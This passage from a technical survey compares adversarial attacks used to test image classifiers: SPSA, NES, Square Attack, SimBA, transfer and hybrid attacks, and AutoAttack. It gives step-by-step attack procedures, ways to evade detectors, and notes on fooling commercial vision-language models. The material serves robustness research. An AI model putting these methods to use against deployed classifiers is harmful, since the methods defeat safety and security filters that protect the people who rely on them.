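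Random sampling also succeeded against k-winners-take-all, a network that PGD had failed to break even with full access to the weights. Xiao and colleagues designed the network to make gradients useless. Each layer keeps only its k largest values and sets the rest to zero. A slight change to the image alters which values it keeps, so the loss jumps. Tramèr and colleagues plotted the loss along a random direction and found such jumps even though the image changed by no more than 0.1%. The gradient gives only the slope between jumps, so it can't be used to predict the loss beyond them.

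Xiao and colleagues had tested the network with gradient-based and transfer attacks but not with score-based ones. On CIFAR-10, with a perturbation budget of 8/255, they reported 13.1% accuracy for an ordinary version and 50.0% for an adversarially trained one. Tramèr and colleagues estimated the average slope around each image from 20,000 random perturbations, in opposite pairs, and repeated this for 100 steps. Accuracy fell to 0% for the ordinary version and 0.16% for the adversarially trained one. They describe this as a black-box attack, although their printed formula averages the model's own gradients at the perturbed images instead of differences in loss. Either way, the attack succeeded by averaging over a region about as wide as the budget, as SPSA and NES do.

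PGD is only one white-box attack, and on a jagged loss it can be weaker than a gradient-free attack. The results therefore also undermine the common assumption that an attack with access to gradients is always at least as strong as one without.

### SPSA as a check on PGD

Uesato and colleagues did not expect PGD to miss failures in adversarially trained networks, since adversarial training adds no rounding, randomness or purification. They tested these networks anyway because a network could learn to mask its gradients during training. Earlier work had shown that this happens when developers train against a simple one-step attack.

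SPSA doesn't use the model's gradients, so if it finds many failures that PGD misses, the gradients are probably misleading. In this case, SPSA succeeded where PGD failed on only 2 of 1,000 images (0.2%). The network kept 47% accuracy under PGD and 51% under SPSA. Together, these figures imply that PGD succeeded on about 40 images where SPSA failed. Pooling the two attacks lowers the upper bound on robust accuracy only from 47% to 46.8%.

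Uesato and colleagues called this "far from conclusive" but took it as one more sign that PGD comes close to the worst case for networks of this kind. By their own argument about obscurity, the result is evidence against masking only to the extent that SPSA would have found failures that masking had hidden from PGD. There is some reason to believe it would have, since the same settings, including a batch of 8,192, had just broken PixelDefend on images of the same size.

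A year later, an overlapping group repeated the check on a stronger model. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues, 2019) extended adversarial training with a large collection of unlabelled images. The best CIFAR-10 network kept 61.1% accuracy under PGD with 200 steps and 20 random restarts, and 64.9% under SPSA with a batch of 8,192 and 40 steps. SPSA rarely did better than PGD on any individual image, and the researchers took this as further evidence that gradient masking did not explain the model's robustness.

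They also ran an attack called MultiTargeted, which reduced the accuracy to 56.3%. The usual margin loss targets whichever wrong class currently has the highest score. MultiTargeted instead runs a separate search towards each class, again with 200 steps and 20 restarts, and keeps the best result. It found failures on at least 4.8% of the test images where PGD had found none, and at least 8.6% where SPSA had found none. On some of the images that only MultiTargeted broke, PGD reached different final losses from different starting points, which the researchers recognise as a sign of gradient masking. The model's gradients were therefore misleading for at least a few images, even though it had passed the SPSA check.

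A second check gives much weaker evidence. *Towards Robust Image Classification Using Sequential Attention Models* (Zoran et al., 2019) compared its own classifier with DENOISE, an earlier adversarially trained network, on ImageNet with a budget of 16/255. Each attack aimed to make the model choose a randomly drawn wrong class. DENOISE classified 66.02% of unchanged images correctly. PGD with 1,000 steps reduced this to 43.39% and produced the target class 32.54% of the time. SPSA, with a batch of 4,096 and 100 steps, left accuracy at 63.7% on a sample of 1,000 images and produced the target class 1.9% of the time.

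Zoran and colleagues conclude that SPSA "does not lower accuracy compared to gradient-based attacks" and take this as further evidence against masking. They concede that the low success rate makes the comparison between models uninformative. It also weakens the conclusion about masking, because SPSA missed nearly all the failures that PGD found and so would probably have missed most others too. An ImageNet picture has about 49 times as many colour values as a CIFAR-10 picture, which makes each SPSA estimate much less accurate for a given number of queries.

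### Failures that both attacks miss

PGD and SPSA usually minimise the same loss. If minimising it leads to images that don't fool the model, both attacks fail, and comparing their results won't reveal the problem.

Uesato and colleagues ran into this problem in 2018 with a detector based on PixelCNN. The detector flags an image as suspicious if PixelCNN considers it too improbable. With a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of ordinary images, it caught 99.7% of the adversarial images that PGD produced on CIFAR-10. The researchers then added a term for improbability to the loss, so that PGD searched for images that were both misclassified and probable:

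new loss = margin loss + λ × (improbability according to PixelCNN)

Here λ sets the weight of the second term. The detector now caught none of the adversarial images, and PixelCNN assigned them higher probability than the original photographs. Both attacks used PGD as the optimiser. Running SPSA on the original margin loss would not have helped, because that loss does not favour images the detector will accept.

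Tramèr and colleagues found the same weakness in a detector by Roth and colleagues, which adds random noise to an image and checks how the class scores change. Roth and colleagues reported a 71.4% detection rate. PGD on the ordinary loss tends to make the model extremely confident in the wrong class, which the detector flags. Tramèr and colleagues instead searched for an image whose scores matched those of an ordinary image from another class. When they also averaged over the noise, their attack fooled the classifier every time without being detected.

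Adaptive attacks are designed for the particular defence under test. Tramèr and colleagues used them to weaken all thirteen defences they studied, even though almost all the developers had already tried adaptive attacks of their own. They argue that no single attack would have worked on every defence, so testers can't automate the process. This applies to SPSA as well as to other standard attacks.

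### Passing an SPSA check and failing later

ME-Net, a defence by Yang and colleagues, passed an SPSA test before Tramèr and colleagues weakened it. It deletes a large random share of an image's pixels, reconstructs the image with a mathematical technique for filling in missing values, and classifies the result. Its designers tested it unusually thoroughly and, according to Tramèr and colleagues, reported that it withstood SPSA, a decision-based attack and several adaptive attacks.

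Tramèr and colleagues first reproduced the main attack used by ME-Net's designers, which combined PGD with BPDA. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, accuracy under this attack was 35% for the standard model and 50% for an adversarially trained version. They then calculated the gradient 40 times at every step, deleting a different random set of pixels each time, and followed the average. This reduced accuracy to 15% and 32%. Adversarial training alone gives the same type of network more than 40% accuracy, so adding ME-Net had made the network less robust.

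Tramèr and colleagues say that SPSA and decision-based attacks do poorly against randomised defences, so passing these tests meant little. SPSA subtracts two measurements that go through different random deletions, so their difference reflects the deletions as well as the change in the image. Suppose, with made-up figures, that a new set of deletions typically shifts the loss by 0.5, while the step from x − δv to x + δv changes it by only 0.02. The difference between the two measurements then varies by about 0.7, or 35 times the change the tester wants to measure. The tester would have to repeat the same pair about 1,250 times and average the results to reduce the noise to the size of that change.

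The noise eventually averages out, but an attack with a fixed number of queries may stop long before then. Tramèr and colleagues suggested that score-based attacks might work well on ME-Net if the tester averaged over the randomness, which would multiply the number of queries.

### The kernel machine study

The clearest recent case of SPSA exposing gradient masking comes from Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*. A kernel machine classifies an input by comparing it with the training examples:

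f(x) = α₁·K(x, x₁) + α₂·K(x, x₂) + … + αₙ·K(x, xₙ)

where K measures how similar two inputs are, x₁ to xₙ are the training examples, and the α values are weights that the model learns. Yadav and colleagues found kernel machines to be more robust than ordinarily trained neural networks on most of the image collections they tried. Since the main results came from gradient-based attacks, they used SPSA to check for masking.

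One family of models failed the check. A random feature classifier approximates a kernel machine by replacing the comparisons with a large number of randomly chosen waves, which makes it faster when the training set is large. For one common kernel, the Laplacian, the frequencies of the waves come from a distribution that occasionally produces extremely high values. Such waves put fine ripples into the loss, like those in the earlier example of x + 0.01·sin(1000x), so the exact gradient may say little about the overall slope. Yadav and colleagues tested a classifier with 50,000 of these features on KMNIST, a collection of handwritten Japanese characters in ten classes:

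| Budget | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy under SPSA |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (unchanged images) | 89.43% | 89.43% |
| 1/255 | 87.22% | 77.11% |
| 8/255 | 84.62% | 30.12% |
| 20/255 | 81.08% | 8.55% |
| 55/255 | 59.37% | 8.04% |

At 8/255, the model's obscurity to PGD was at least 54.5 percentage points. At 20/255, SPSA reduced its accuracy to below the 10% expected from random guessing, while PGD reduced it only to 81.08%. Even without the SPSA results, the model's 59.37% accuracy under PGD at 55/255 looks implausibly high for a model without adversarial training, because PGD reduced an ordinary neural network to 0.07% on the same images.

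Random feature classifiers based on the Gaussian kernel, which draws extreme frequencies less often than the Laplacian kernel, did not show this failure. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images, one such model kept 42.91% accuracy under PGD and 49.19% under SPSA with a budget of 8/255, so PGD was the stronger attack. Yadav and colleagues think PGD can recover from occasional bad gradients over many steps, but not when the ripples are as severe as in the Laplacian case. They acknowledge that they have not fully characterised the effect.

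They used a very small version of SPSA, averaging 16 random vectors per gradient estimate, or 32 for models that use logistic regression. For all but the smallest budgets, the measurement distance was 0.001, a tenth of what Uesato and colleagues used. The attack's weakness doesn't matter for the Laplacian classifiers, because the failures it found are real however few queries it used.

The figures reported by Yadav and colleagues don't support their claim that SPSA's weaker results confirm the absence of gradient masking in the models that passed. On Fashion-MNIST with a budget of 32/255, PGD left a support vector machine with a Laplacian kernel at 12.67% accuracy, while SPSA left it at 49.28%. If the model had masked its gradients so badly that PGD left 45% accuracy, and SPSA's result had stayed the same, SPSA would still have looked like the weaker attack. The model would have passed even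 though masking had raised its accuracy under PGD by more than 32 percentage points. A pass against SPSA at this strength rules out only extreme masking, like that in the random feature classifiers.

This affects how well the check supports the paper's more striking results. For example, a Gaussian kernel machine with logistic regression kept 73.4% accuracy on KMNIST at 40/255, compared with 28.0% for an adversarially trained neural network. Yadav and colleagues argue that kernel machines should have smooth losses on which gradient-based attacks work well. If so, the 73.4% figure may be close to correct, but this argument is better evidence for it than the comparison with a 32-vector SPSA attack.

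A tester can learn how strongly passing an SPSA test suggests robustness by first running SPSA on a model known to be weak, as *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* recommends for attacks in general. Uesato and colleagues' 2018 paper includes suitable ImageNet data from attacks on an undefended network with 75% accuracy on unchanged images, using a perturbation budget of 2. With a batch of 8,192, SPSA reduced the network's accuracy to 0%. With a batch of 256 and up to 300 steps, accuracy was still 29%, so a defended model that scored 29% at that setting would have shown no sign of being robust. In the kernel study, the small neural network LeNet could serve as the weak model. PGD reduces its accuracy to 0.18% on Fashion-MNIST at 20/255, so any accuracy above that under SPSA would directly measure the failures SPSA misses.

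## SPSA compared with other query attacks and with transfer attacks

SPSA is one of many attacks that need no gradients. Some later attacks fool an image classifier with fewer than 100 queries on average, while Uesato and colleagues' SPSA settings allow about 800,000 queries per image. These figures come from very different tests, though, and most published query counts can't be compared directly.

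### What makes a comparison fair

To compare two attacks fairly, researchers should tune both and run them on the same model with the same goal, loss, perturbation budget and query limit. Changing any of these can matter more than the choice of attack. Two methods later than SPSA show how much query counts can vary. Square Attack averaged 197 queries on one ImageNet network and 31 on another, while SimBA needed 1,665 queries to cause any misclassification and 7,899 to cause a particular one. The loss also affects the other settings. In *Practical Black-box Attacks on Deep Neural Networks using Efficient Query Mechanisms*, Bhagoji, He and colleagues used a measurement distance of 0.01 for a loss based on logits but 1.0 for the usual training loss, because probabilities respond less to small changes in the image.

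Attacks being compared should also have the same information. In *SoK*, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) surveyed 164 black-box attacks and found that some papers let the new attack use information that they didn't give to the older attacks. When Suya, Suri and colleagues gave one of these older attacks access to surrogate models, the newer attack was no longer better.

Average query counts can mislead because researchers usually count only successful attacks. In a test on the Inception v3 network by Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (*Square Attack*, 2019), a version of SimBA averaged 651 queries and Square Attack averaged 1,100. But SimBA failed on 35.5% of the images and Square Attack on only 7.1%, so Square Attack's average included many hard images that SimBA's left out. On the images that all the tested attacks fooled, SimBA averaged 647 queries and Square Attack 352.

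An attack can also save queries by making larger changes to the image. Guo, Gardner and colleagues (2019), in *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, therefore judge attacks on success rate, number of queries and size of change together. (Guo also led the work on the JPEG defence.)

An attack's strength can mean how far it eventually lowers the model's accuracy with unlimited queries, which matters most when testing a defence, or how much it achieves per query when queries are limited. Carlini and colleagues describe SPSA as an attack made for testing defences and NES as one made for working with few queries. The two goals can conflict. Uesato and colleagues found that SPSA began to find failures sooner with a small batch but found them more reliably in the end with a large one.

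### SPSA, NES and ZOO

Uesato and colleagues ran all three methods on 100 ImageNet images against ResNet-50, an undefended network with 75% accuracy. The budget was 2 out of 255, and each attack had up to 300 steps. The network's remaining accuracy was:

| Batch size | SPSA | NES | ZOO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 29% | 30% | 72% |
| 512 | 21% | 22% | 69% |
| 2,048 | 2% | 2% | 43% |
| 8,192 | 0% | 0% | 10% |

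The original caption labels these numbers as success rates, but the text below it describes them as accuracy. Only accuracy makes sense, because an attack's success rate would not fall with more queries.

SPSA and NES never differ by more than one image. ZOO does much worse because, with a batch of 256, even 300 steps can cover only about half of the 150,528 values in the image. ZOO also ran without its shortcuts for large images, so the table understates what the full attack can do. The difference mattered less on the smaller images of CIFAR-10, where all three methods reduced an undefended network's accuracy to 0% with fewer than 32,768 queries. SPSA brought it below 5% after 2,048 queries.

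Hayes (2018), in *A note on hyperparameters in black-box adversarial examples*, compared SPSA and NES more equally by using both in the same PGD attack. The test used 1,000 images of 299 by 299 pixels and a perturbation budget of 0.05, or about 13 out of 255. Each attack had to make the network choose the class to which it had originally assigned the lowest probability, using fewer than a million queries. Hayes also tried a one-sided version of SPSA, which compares f(x + δΔ) with f(x) instead of f(x − δΔ). This version can reuse f(x) for every random direction, so it needs only about half as many queries per estimate.

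| Method | δ = 0.01 | δ = 0.001 | δ = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPSA, two-sided | 100%, 14,586 queries | 100%, 17,442 | 100%, 19,916 |
| NES, two-sided | 100%, 14,815 queries | 100%, 17,723 | 100%, 20,222 |
| SPSA, one-sided | 9.88%, 50,206 queries | 91.59%, 23,816 | 99.89%, 10,244 |

The percentages are success rates, and the query counts are medians. Two-sided SPSA and NES are within 2% of each other at every distance. Drawing the entries of the random vectors uniformly between −1 and 1 gave similar results, and Hayes concludes that the choice of random direction is largely unimportant.

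The last row shows why tuning δ matters. One-sided SPSA almost always fails at δ = 0.01, but at δ = 0.0001 it needs fewer queries than any two-sided attack in the test. This is probably because curvature adds an error to the one-sided gradient estimate, and that error shrinks with δ. The effect of curvature cancels only in the two-sided version.

*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) compared more attacks on eight CIFAR-10 models, most of them defended. It limited perturbations to 8/255 and queries to 20,000 per image. The table gives the accuracy under attack of five of the models. BIM is a white-box attack very similar to PGD, and the last column gives the result for the most successful of four transfer attacks.

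| Model | BIM | NES | SPSA | NATTACK | Best transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 70.3% |
| Adversarial training with PGD | 48.3% | 65.5% | 61.1% | 48.6% | 70.0% |
| TRADES (a variant of adversarial training) | 56.8% | 66.7% | 64.9% | 55.8% | 70.5% |
| JPEG compression | 3.2% | 2.1% | 2.1% | 0.0% | 58.9% |
| Random self-ensemble | 23.5% | 79.7% | 78.7% | 48.6% | 59.8% |

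On each of the eight models, SPSA matched NES or beat it by up to 4.4 percentage points. The researchers used the same settings for every model, so a lead this small could disappear with tuning.

NATTACK outperforms SPSA more clearly. It learns a Gaussian distribution around the image from which a random sample is likely to be adversarial, rather than estimating the gradient at the image. On the network trained with PGD, it reduced accuracy 12.5 points further than SPSA under the same query limit and came within 0.3 points of the white-box attack. This is the most direct evidence that a score-only attack can beat SPSA.

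The same row also shows how much SPSA depends on the number of queries. With 20,000 queries, it left the network's accuracy 12.8 points higher than BIM did. In Uesato and colleagues' earlier test of a similar network, SPSA could use up to about 800,000 queries and left accuracy only 4 points higher than PGD did.

### Grouped finite differences

Bhagoji and colleagues tried SPSA in 2018 but preferred an attack that divides the image's colour values at random into groups of eight. For each group, it raises all eight values together, queries the model, then lowers them and queries again. The two queries give the group's average slope, which the attack uses for all eight values. A CIFAR-10 image has 384 groups, so a full estimate takes 768 queries, compared with 6,144 when measuring one value at a time. Ten steps take 7,680 queries.

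| Attack | MNIST, ε = 0.3, 8,000 queries | CIFAR-10, ε = 8, 7,680 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Grouped finite differences | 98.4% success | 99.0% success |
| SPSA | 96.7% success | 88.0% success |

MNIST is a collection of small images of handwritten digits. Bhagoji and colleagues attribute the result to SPSA being much more sensitive to the measurement distance δ and the move size α, its two step sizes.

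The figures are consistent with a badly chosen step size. On CIFAR-10, SPSA's changes to the images were about half as large as the grouped attack's (an L2 norm of 44.4 against 80.5). A budget of 8 allows up to 443, so SPSA could have searched much further.

The two attacks also divided their queries differently, with SPSA taking about 4,000 steps with one pair of measurements each and the grouped attack taking ten steps with 384 pairs each. Bhagoji and colleagues describe SPSA as drawing Gaussian directions, which would make their version closer to NES. The experiment therefore shows that grouped finite differences can work very well on small images, but not that they would beat a well-tuned SPSA attack with large batches.

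### Attacks that exploit the structure of images

SPSA treats an image's colour values as an unordered list, so it would work equally well if someone shuffled the pixels the same way before every query and unshuffled them inside the model. Most later attacks use the structure of real images to reduce the number of queries they need.

Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry did this in 2018 with the bandit attack, which relies on two assumptions, or priors. One is that neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradient entries. The other is that the gradient changes little from one step to the next. The attack works roughly as follows:

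1. Divide the image into square tiles and keep a running guess of the gradient, with one number per tile and colour.
2. Draw a random change to the guess, and form two variants by adding and subtracting it.
3. Query the model at two images, each moved slightly in the direction of one variant.
4. Adjust the guess towards the variant that did better, in proportion to the difference.
5. Move the image along the new guess, and repeat from step 2.

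For a 224 by 224 photograph, tiles of 4 by 4 pixels would reduce the number of unknown values from 150,528 to 9,408. SPSA with Adam also carries information from step to step, but it draws each new measurement direction independently of earlier results.

*Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization* (2019) gives a useful comparison because it tunes both the bandit attack and NES with a grid search. Its own attack changes each pixel value by either +ε or −ε, starting with large blocks of pixels and then dividing them into smaller ones. On the images where NES succeeded, this attack needed 91% fewer queries than NES and 53% fewer than the bandit attack. These figures imply that the bandit attack needed about a fifth as many queries as NES (0.09 ÷ 0.47 ≈ 0.19). Because NES and SPSA perform almost identically per query, the bandit attack would probably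 beat SPSA by a similar margin.

SimBA, the attack by Guo and colleagues, is simpler still. It picks a random direction from a fixed list, adds a small step in that direction to the image and queries the model. If the probability of the correct class falls, it keeps the step. Otherwise, it tries subtracting the step, and if that doesn't help either, it moves on to the next direction. Each update takes 1.4 to 1.5 queries on average. A direction can be a single colour value or a smooth wave across the whole picture. In one check, adding or subtracting the step lowered the probability for 98% of the smooth waves and 73% of the single colour values.

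SimBA never reuses a direction, and its directions are all at right angles to one another, so T accepted steps of size s produce a total change of size s × √T. With s = 0.2, for example, 400 accepted steps produce a change of size 4.

| Attack on ResNet-50 | Average queries | Success | Average size of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 28,174 | 85.4% | 8.27 |
| Bandit attack | 5,251 | 80.5% | 5.00 |
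| SimBA, single values | 1,665 | 98.6% | 3.98 |
| SimBA, smooth waves | 1,283 | 97.8% | 3.06 |

In these tests by Guo and colleagues, SimBA did best on all three measures, but the other two attacks used default settings. NES also changes every pixel value by the same amount at each step, which suits a limit on the change to each pixel but produces a large total squared change. The ranking partly reversed when Andriushchenko and colleagues capped the size of the change at 5 and the number of queries at 10,000. On ResNet-50, SimBA with smooth waves failed on 12.7% of the images, compared with 6.8% for the bandit attack. The published evidence therefore doesn't settle whether SimBA is stronger than the bandit attack, and neither test included SPSA.

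### Square Attack

Square Attack has had the most influence on standard testing. It makes no attempt to estimate a gradient and relies on random search, which means proposing a change and keeping it if it helps. With a per-pixel budget, it works like this:

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, shift each colour by either +ε or −ε at random.
2. Choose a square at a random position. At first, it covers 5% of the image.
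3. For each colour, choose a random sign and set the change throughout the square to +ε or −ε accordingly.
4. Query the model once. Keep the new square if the margin loss has fallen, and otherwise discard it.
5. Repeat from step 2, making the squares smaller on a fixed schedule, until the model is wrong or the queries run out.

In a 224 by 224 pixel photograph, the squares start with sides of about 50 pixels and shrink to 3 pixels by the end of a 10,000-query run.

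Square Attack works so well for two reasons. First, successful attacks under a per-pixel limit usually end with almost every value at the edge of its budget, so Square Attack searches only among such images, except where a value would leave the valid colour range. SPSA starts inside the budget and has to reach the edge. Second, squares suit convolutional networks, which process an image through small square filters. If an attack can change only a fixed number of pixels, arranging them in a square completely fills the largest number of these filters.

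Andriushchenko and colleagues tested the design by removing parts of it. On ResNet-50, with ε = 0.05, the full attack averaged 73 queries. Starting from random noise instead of stripes raised the average to 91. Choosing a separate random sign for every value in the square raised it to 153, and scattering those values across the image raised it to 401. Even the scattered version needed fewer queries than the bandit attack, which averaged 727 on the same network.

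| Attack, ε = 0.05 | Inception v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit attack | 957 queries, 3.4% failed | 727, 1.4% | 394, 2.0% |
| SignHunter | 471 queries, 1.0% failed | 129, 0.1% | 95, 0.3% |
| Square Attack | 197 queries, 0.3% failed | 73, 0.0% | 31, 0.0% |

The SignHunter attack estimates only the signs of the gradient's components. On VGG-16, Square Attack needed a median of one query, so its initial stripes alone were enough in at least half of its successful attacks.

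This comparison doesn't include SPSA, and other published results don't provide an exact substitute. Uesato and colleagues used a perturbation budget of 2 out of 255, less than a sixth of the 12.75 used by Andriushchenko and colleagues. Hayes also used 12.75 but required a particular wrong class. The best estimate comes from combining several comparisons. SPSA needs about as many queries as NES, the bandit attack needed about a fifth as many as NES, and Square Attack needed between a fifth and a thirteenth as many as the bandit attack. If these ratios held across models, Square Attack would need less than 5% of SPSA's queries. The true figure could be quite different, but tuning alone is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

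Square Attack is also strong when the tester can make many queries. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested it on two defences, clean logit pairing and logit squeezing, that earlier researchers had broken only by running PGD from as many as 10,000 starting points. On an MNIST network with clean logit pairing, accuracy was 62.4% after a single PGD run and 4.1% after 10,000 runs. One run of Square Attack with 20,000 queries reduced accuracy to 6.1%, compared with 33.3% for the bandit attack. Testers use SPSA to detect this kind of gradient masking, and Square Attack detected it without estimating a gradient.

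### Transfer attacks

A transfer attack needs a suitable surrogate, either a public model built for the same task or one the tester trains on the target's outputs. Using several surrogates at once makes the attack less likely to exploit a quirk of one model. Suya and colleagues also list techniques such as varying the image during the attack and targeting the surrogate's internal features instead of its final scores.

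Goodfellow and colleagues' linear model shows why similarity matters. In the earlier example, a tester who knew the sign of every weight could shift the sum by about 15. Suppose the tester instead takes the signs from a surrogate that agrees with the target on a fraction a of them. Each wrong sign cancels a right one, so the shift becomes

15 × (2a − 1)

If 55% of the two models' signs match, the shift is 1.5, which is a tenth of the maximum but nearly 40 times the 0.04 that random signs typically produce. If 50% match, the surrogate doesn't help the tester. A surrogate that only weakly resembles an undefended model can therefore be enough for the attack to work, but a slightly weaker resemblance can make it fail.

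The training method affects this resemblance. Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023) found in *BlackboxBench* that adversarial examples transfer better between models trained in the same way. Dong and colleagues found that examples made on weaker models rarely fooled adversarially trained ones, so they used one adversarially trained network as the surrogate for the other seven CIFAR-10 models.

In Uesato and colleagues' table, the best transfer attack left the undefended network with 70.3% accuracy, while SPSA, NES and BIM all reduced it to 0%. A tester who ran only transfer attacks could have concluded that a completely vulnerable model was fairly robust. Uesato and colleagues point out that a model with no robustness can score anywhere from zero to its ordinary accuracy under a transfer attack, depending on the surrogate. The guided denoiser and other defences that had resisted transfer attacks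 failed for the same reason.

A successful transfer exposes a real failure in the target model, but it can make the attack look more practical than it is. Dong and colleagues, for example, assume that a transfer attacker has the target's training data, which an outsider testing a commercial model would rarely have. *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting* (2025) argues that the popular way of evaluating transfer attacks relies on an assumption that violates the black-box setting, and proposes a framework that gives the attacker no prior knowledge of the target.

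Transfer attacks are the better choice when the tester can't get scores or can't query the target at all. Suya and colleagues give the example of someone writing malware to get past a classifier that only the victim can run. Transfer attacks are also better when queries are expensive. Guo and colleagues quote a price of $1.50 per 1,000 queries for Google's image-labelling service. At that price, a full SPSA run of 819,200 queries would cost about $1,230 per image.

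The third situation is a model whose answers vary randomly. The random self-ensemble in Dong and colleagues' table adds noise inside the network and averages the predictions. It kept 78.7% accuracy under SPSA but only 59.8% under the best transfer attack. The noise makes SPSA's estimates unreliable, whereas a transfer attack searches only on the surrogate and never measures the noisy loss. This was the only one of the eight models on which transfer beat SPSA.

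The recent attacks on commercial vision-language models mostly belong to the first situation, because these systems normally reply in text, without class scores. Jia and colleagues showed that images made on public models can still fool them. They did not test a score-based attack on the same targets with the same goal, so their results don't show that transfer is stronger than SPSA. They also allowed perturbations twice as large as the usual limit for CIFAR-10, which makes success easier.

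### Hybrids of query and transfer attacks

A tester with both a surrogate and access to scores can use them together in a hybrid attack. Suya and colleagues divide these attacks into two main types. In one, the tester uses the surrogate to find a better starting image for the query attack or better directions to measure. In the other, the tester uses the target's answers to improve the surrogate, so that the images it produces transfer better.

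P-RGF, which Dong and colleagues describe briefly, is of the first type. It uses the surrogate's gradient to estimate the target's more accurately. In the linear example, a measurement along a random direction typically finds a change of 0.04, while one along the signs of the surrogate's gradient finds a change of 1.5 when 55% of those signs are right. The tester can also check the surrogate with only two queries along its gradient, which show whether the target's loss responds. If it doesn't, the search can fall back on random directions.

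*RobustBlack* (2024) describes two hybrids that are more elaborate. TREMBA uses surrogates to train a network that generates adversarial changes, then queries the target to search among the changes the network can produce. BASES attacks a group of surrogates together and uses the target's outputs to adjust each surrogate's weight.

Zheng and colleagues provide the broadest evidence that combining queries with surrogate models works. They implemented 29 query attacks and 30 transfer attacks and ran 14,950 evaluations on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The best score-based attack, MCG, uses surrogates, and surrogate-assisted attacks as a group needed fewer queries and made smaller changes to the image. These savings don't account for the work of obtaining the surrogate. Andriushchenko and colleagues point out that training one for ImageNet can take a great deal of computation, so the combination makes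 most sense when a good public model already exists.

### SPSA's place in current testing

AutoAttack, now the standard test for image classifiers, uses Square Attack rather than SPSA as its gradient-free component. It runs a fixed sequence of four attacks, which *Standard-Deviation-Inspired Regularization for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2024) lists as APGD-CE, APGD-T, FAB-T and Square Attack. APGD-CE and APGD-T are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. APGD-CE increases the training loss, while APGD-T targets particular wrong classes. FAB-T searches for the smallest change to the input that makes the model wrong. These three are white-box attacks that rely on useful gradients, so AutoAttack includes Square Attack to catch failures that masked gradients would hide.

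Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) report in *Adversarial Frontiers* that RobustBench, a widely used ranking of robust models, still relies on AutoAttack. They criticise AutoAttack for testing only one budget and for not showing how close it comes to the worst case. They propose instead a set of gradient-based attacks that search for the smallest successful change. They tested the set on 13 models not used to design it, and compared how closely each method matched the best results from all their attacks across a range of budgets. With a per-pixel limit, the new set matched or beat AutoAttack on 10 of the 13 models.

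Because the new set contains no gradient-free attack, this result suggests that such attacks add little when a model's gradients are useful. But all 13 models were adversarially trained, which rarely causes severe gradient masking, so the result doesn't show how much gradient-free attacks add against defences that hide or destroy gradients. Those defences are the main reason to run SPSA or Square Attack on a model with open weights.

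Researchers still use SPSA as an extra check. The 2024 regularisation paper ran it alongside AutoAttack, with 100 steps and 256 samples per estimate, and Yadav and colleagues used it in their kernel machine study. Both studies used small batches, so a model's withstanding the attack is weak evidence that it is robust.

For image classifiers that return scores, SPSA is now a fairly weak attack for the number of queries it uses. It is stronger than the basic version of ZOO on large images, and stronger than transfer attacks on most of the models that Dong and colleagues tested. It matches NES, but NATTACK has beaten it in direct comparison. Strong but indirect evidence suggests that the bandit attack, Square Attack and the best hybrids have also overtaken it. Papers report better results for SimBA and grouped finite differences than for SPSA or NES, but the attacks weren't tuned equally in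 those tests.

SPSA still has two practical advantages over Square Attack. It can send thousands of queries at once, whereas Square Attack needs each answer before it can propose the next square for the same image. SPSA also makes no assumption about how the input values are arranged, so a tester can apply it to sensor readings or other data in which a square patch has no meaning. On images, a tester who can run both should start with Square Attack and then try SPSA on the images on which Square Attack fails.

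## Convergence conditions and high-dimensional inputs

The mathematical case for SPSA is a theorem that the search reaches a minimum with probability 1 if the function and the search meet certain conditions. An SPSA attack on a neural network breaks several of these conditions, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the attack will find a failure, even if one exists. SPSA also estimates the gradient from two measurements regardless of the number of variables, but the estimate gets less accurate as that number grows.

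### Spall's conditions

In Spall's basic version, each step of the search has the form

x(next) = x − aₖ·ĝ

where ĝ is the SPSA estimate from one pair of measurements, aₖ is the step size at step k, and cₖ is the measurement distance at that step. Chen, Duncan and Pasik-Duncan (1999), in *A Kiefer–Wolfowitz Algorithm with Randomized Differences*, list the conditions that Spall used in 1992. Li, Xia and Xu (2022), in *Simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation*, give almost the same set for a variant that needs only one measurement per step on average. The main conditions are:

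1. Both aₖ and cₖ shrink towards zero, with Σaₖ = ∞ and Σ(aₖ/cₖ)² < ∞.
2. The function has a bounded third derivative, at least near the points that the search visits.
3. The entries of Δ are independent and symmetric around zero, and the average of 1/|Δᵢ| is finite.
4. Measurement noise has bounded variance and doesn't favour either side of a pair.
5. The search stays within some bounded region and keeps returning to places from which the slope leads down to the minimum.

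The first sum in condition 1 must be infinite so that the search can travel any distance. The second must be finite so that the noise, which division by 2cₖ magnifies, eventually averages out. A common choice makes aₖ proportional to k^−0.602 and cₖ proportional to k^−0.101. The terms of the second sum then shrink as k^−1.002, just fast enough to keep the sum finite, which requires an exponent below −1. By the hundredth step, aₖ has fallen to about 6% of its first value and cₖ to about 63%.

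Chen and colleagues consider Spall's conditions restrictive. Their version pulls the search back whenever it strays too far, so they don't have to assume that the search stays bounded. They also replace the third-derivative condition with a weaker one, that the gradient not change too abruptly. In exchange, they require the function to have only one local extremum, and they warn that with several the search may get stuck at the wrong one.

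### Where the attack departs from them

| Assumption in the theory | Uesato and colleagues' attack |
|---|---|
| Step size and measurement distance shrink to zero | Both stay at 0.01 |
| The number of steps is unlimited | At most 100 steps |
| Each step is proportional to the estimate | Adam rescales every entry |
| The variables have no limits | Projection keeps them within the budget |
| The function is smooth | The loss has kinks |
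| The random entries have finite inverse moments | Satisfied, because they are random signs |
| The search stays bounded | Satisfied, because of the budget |

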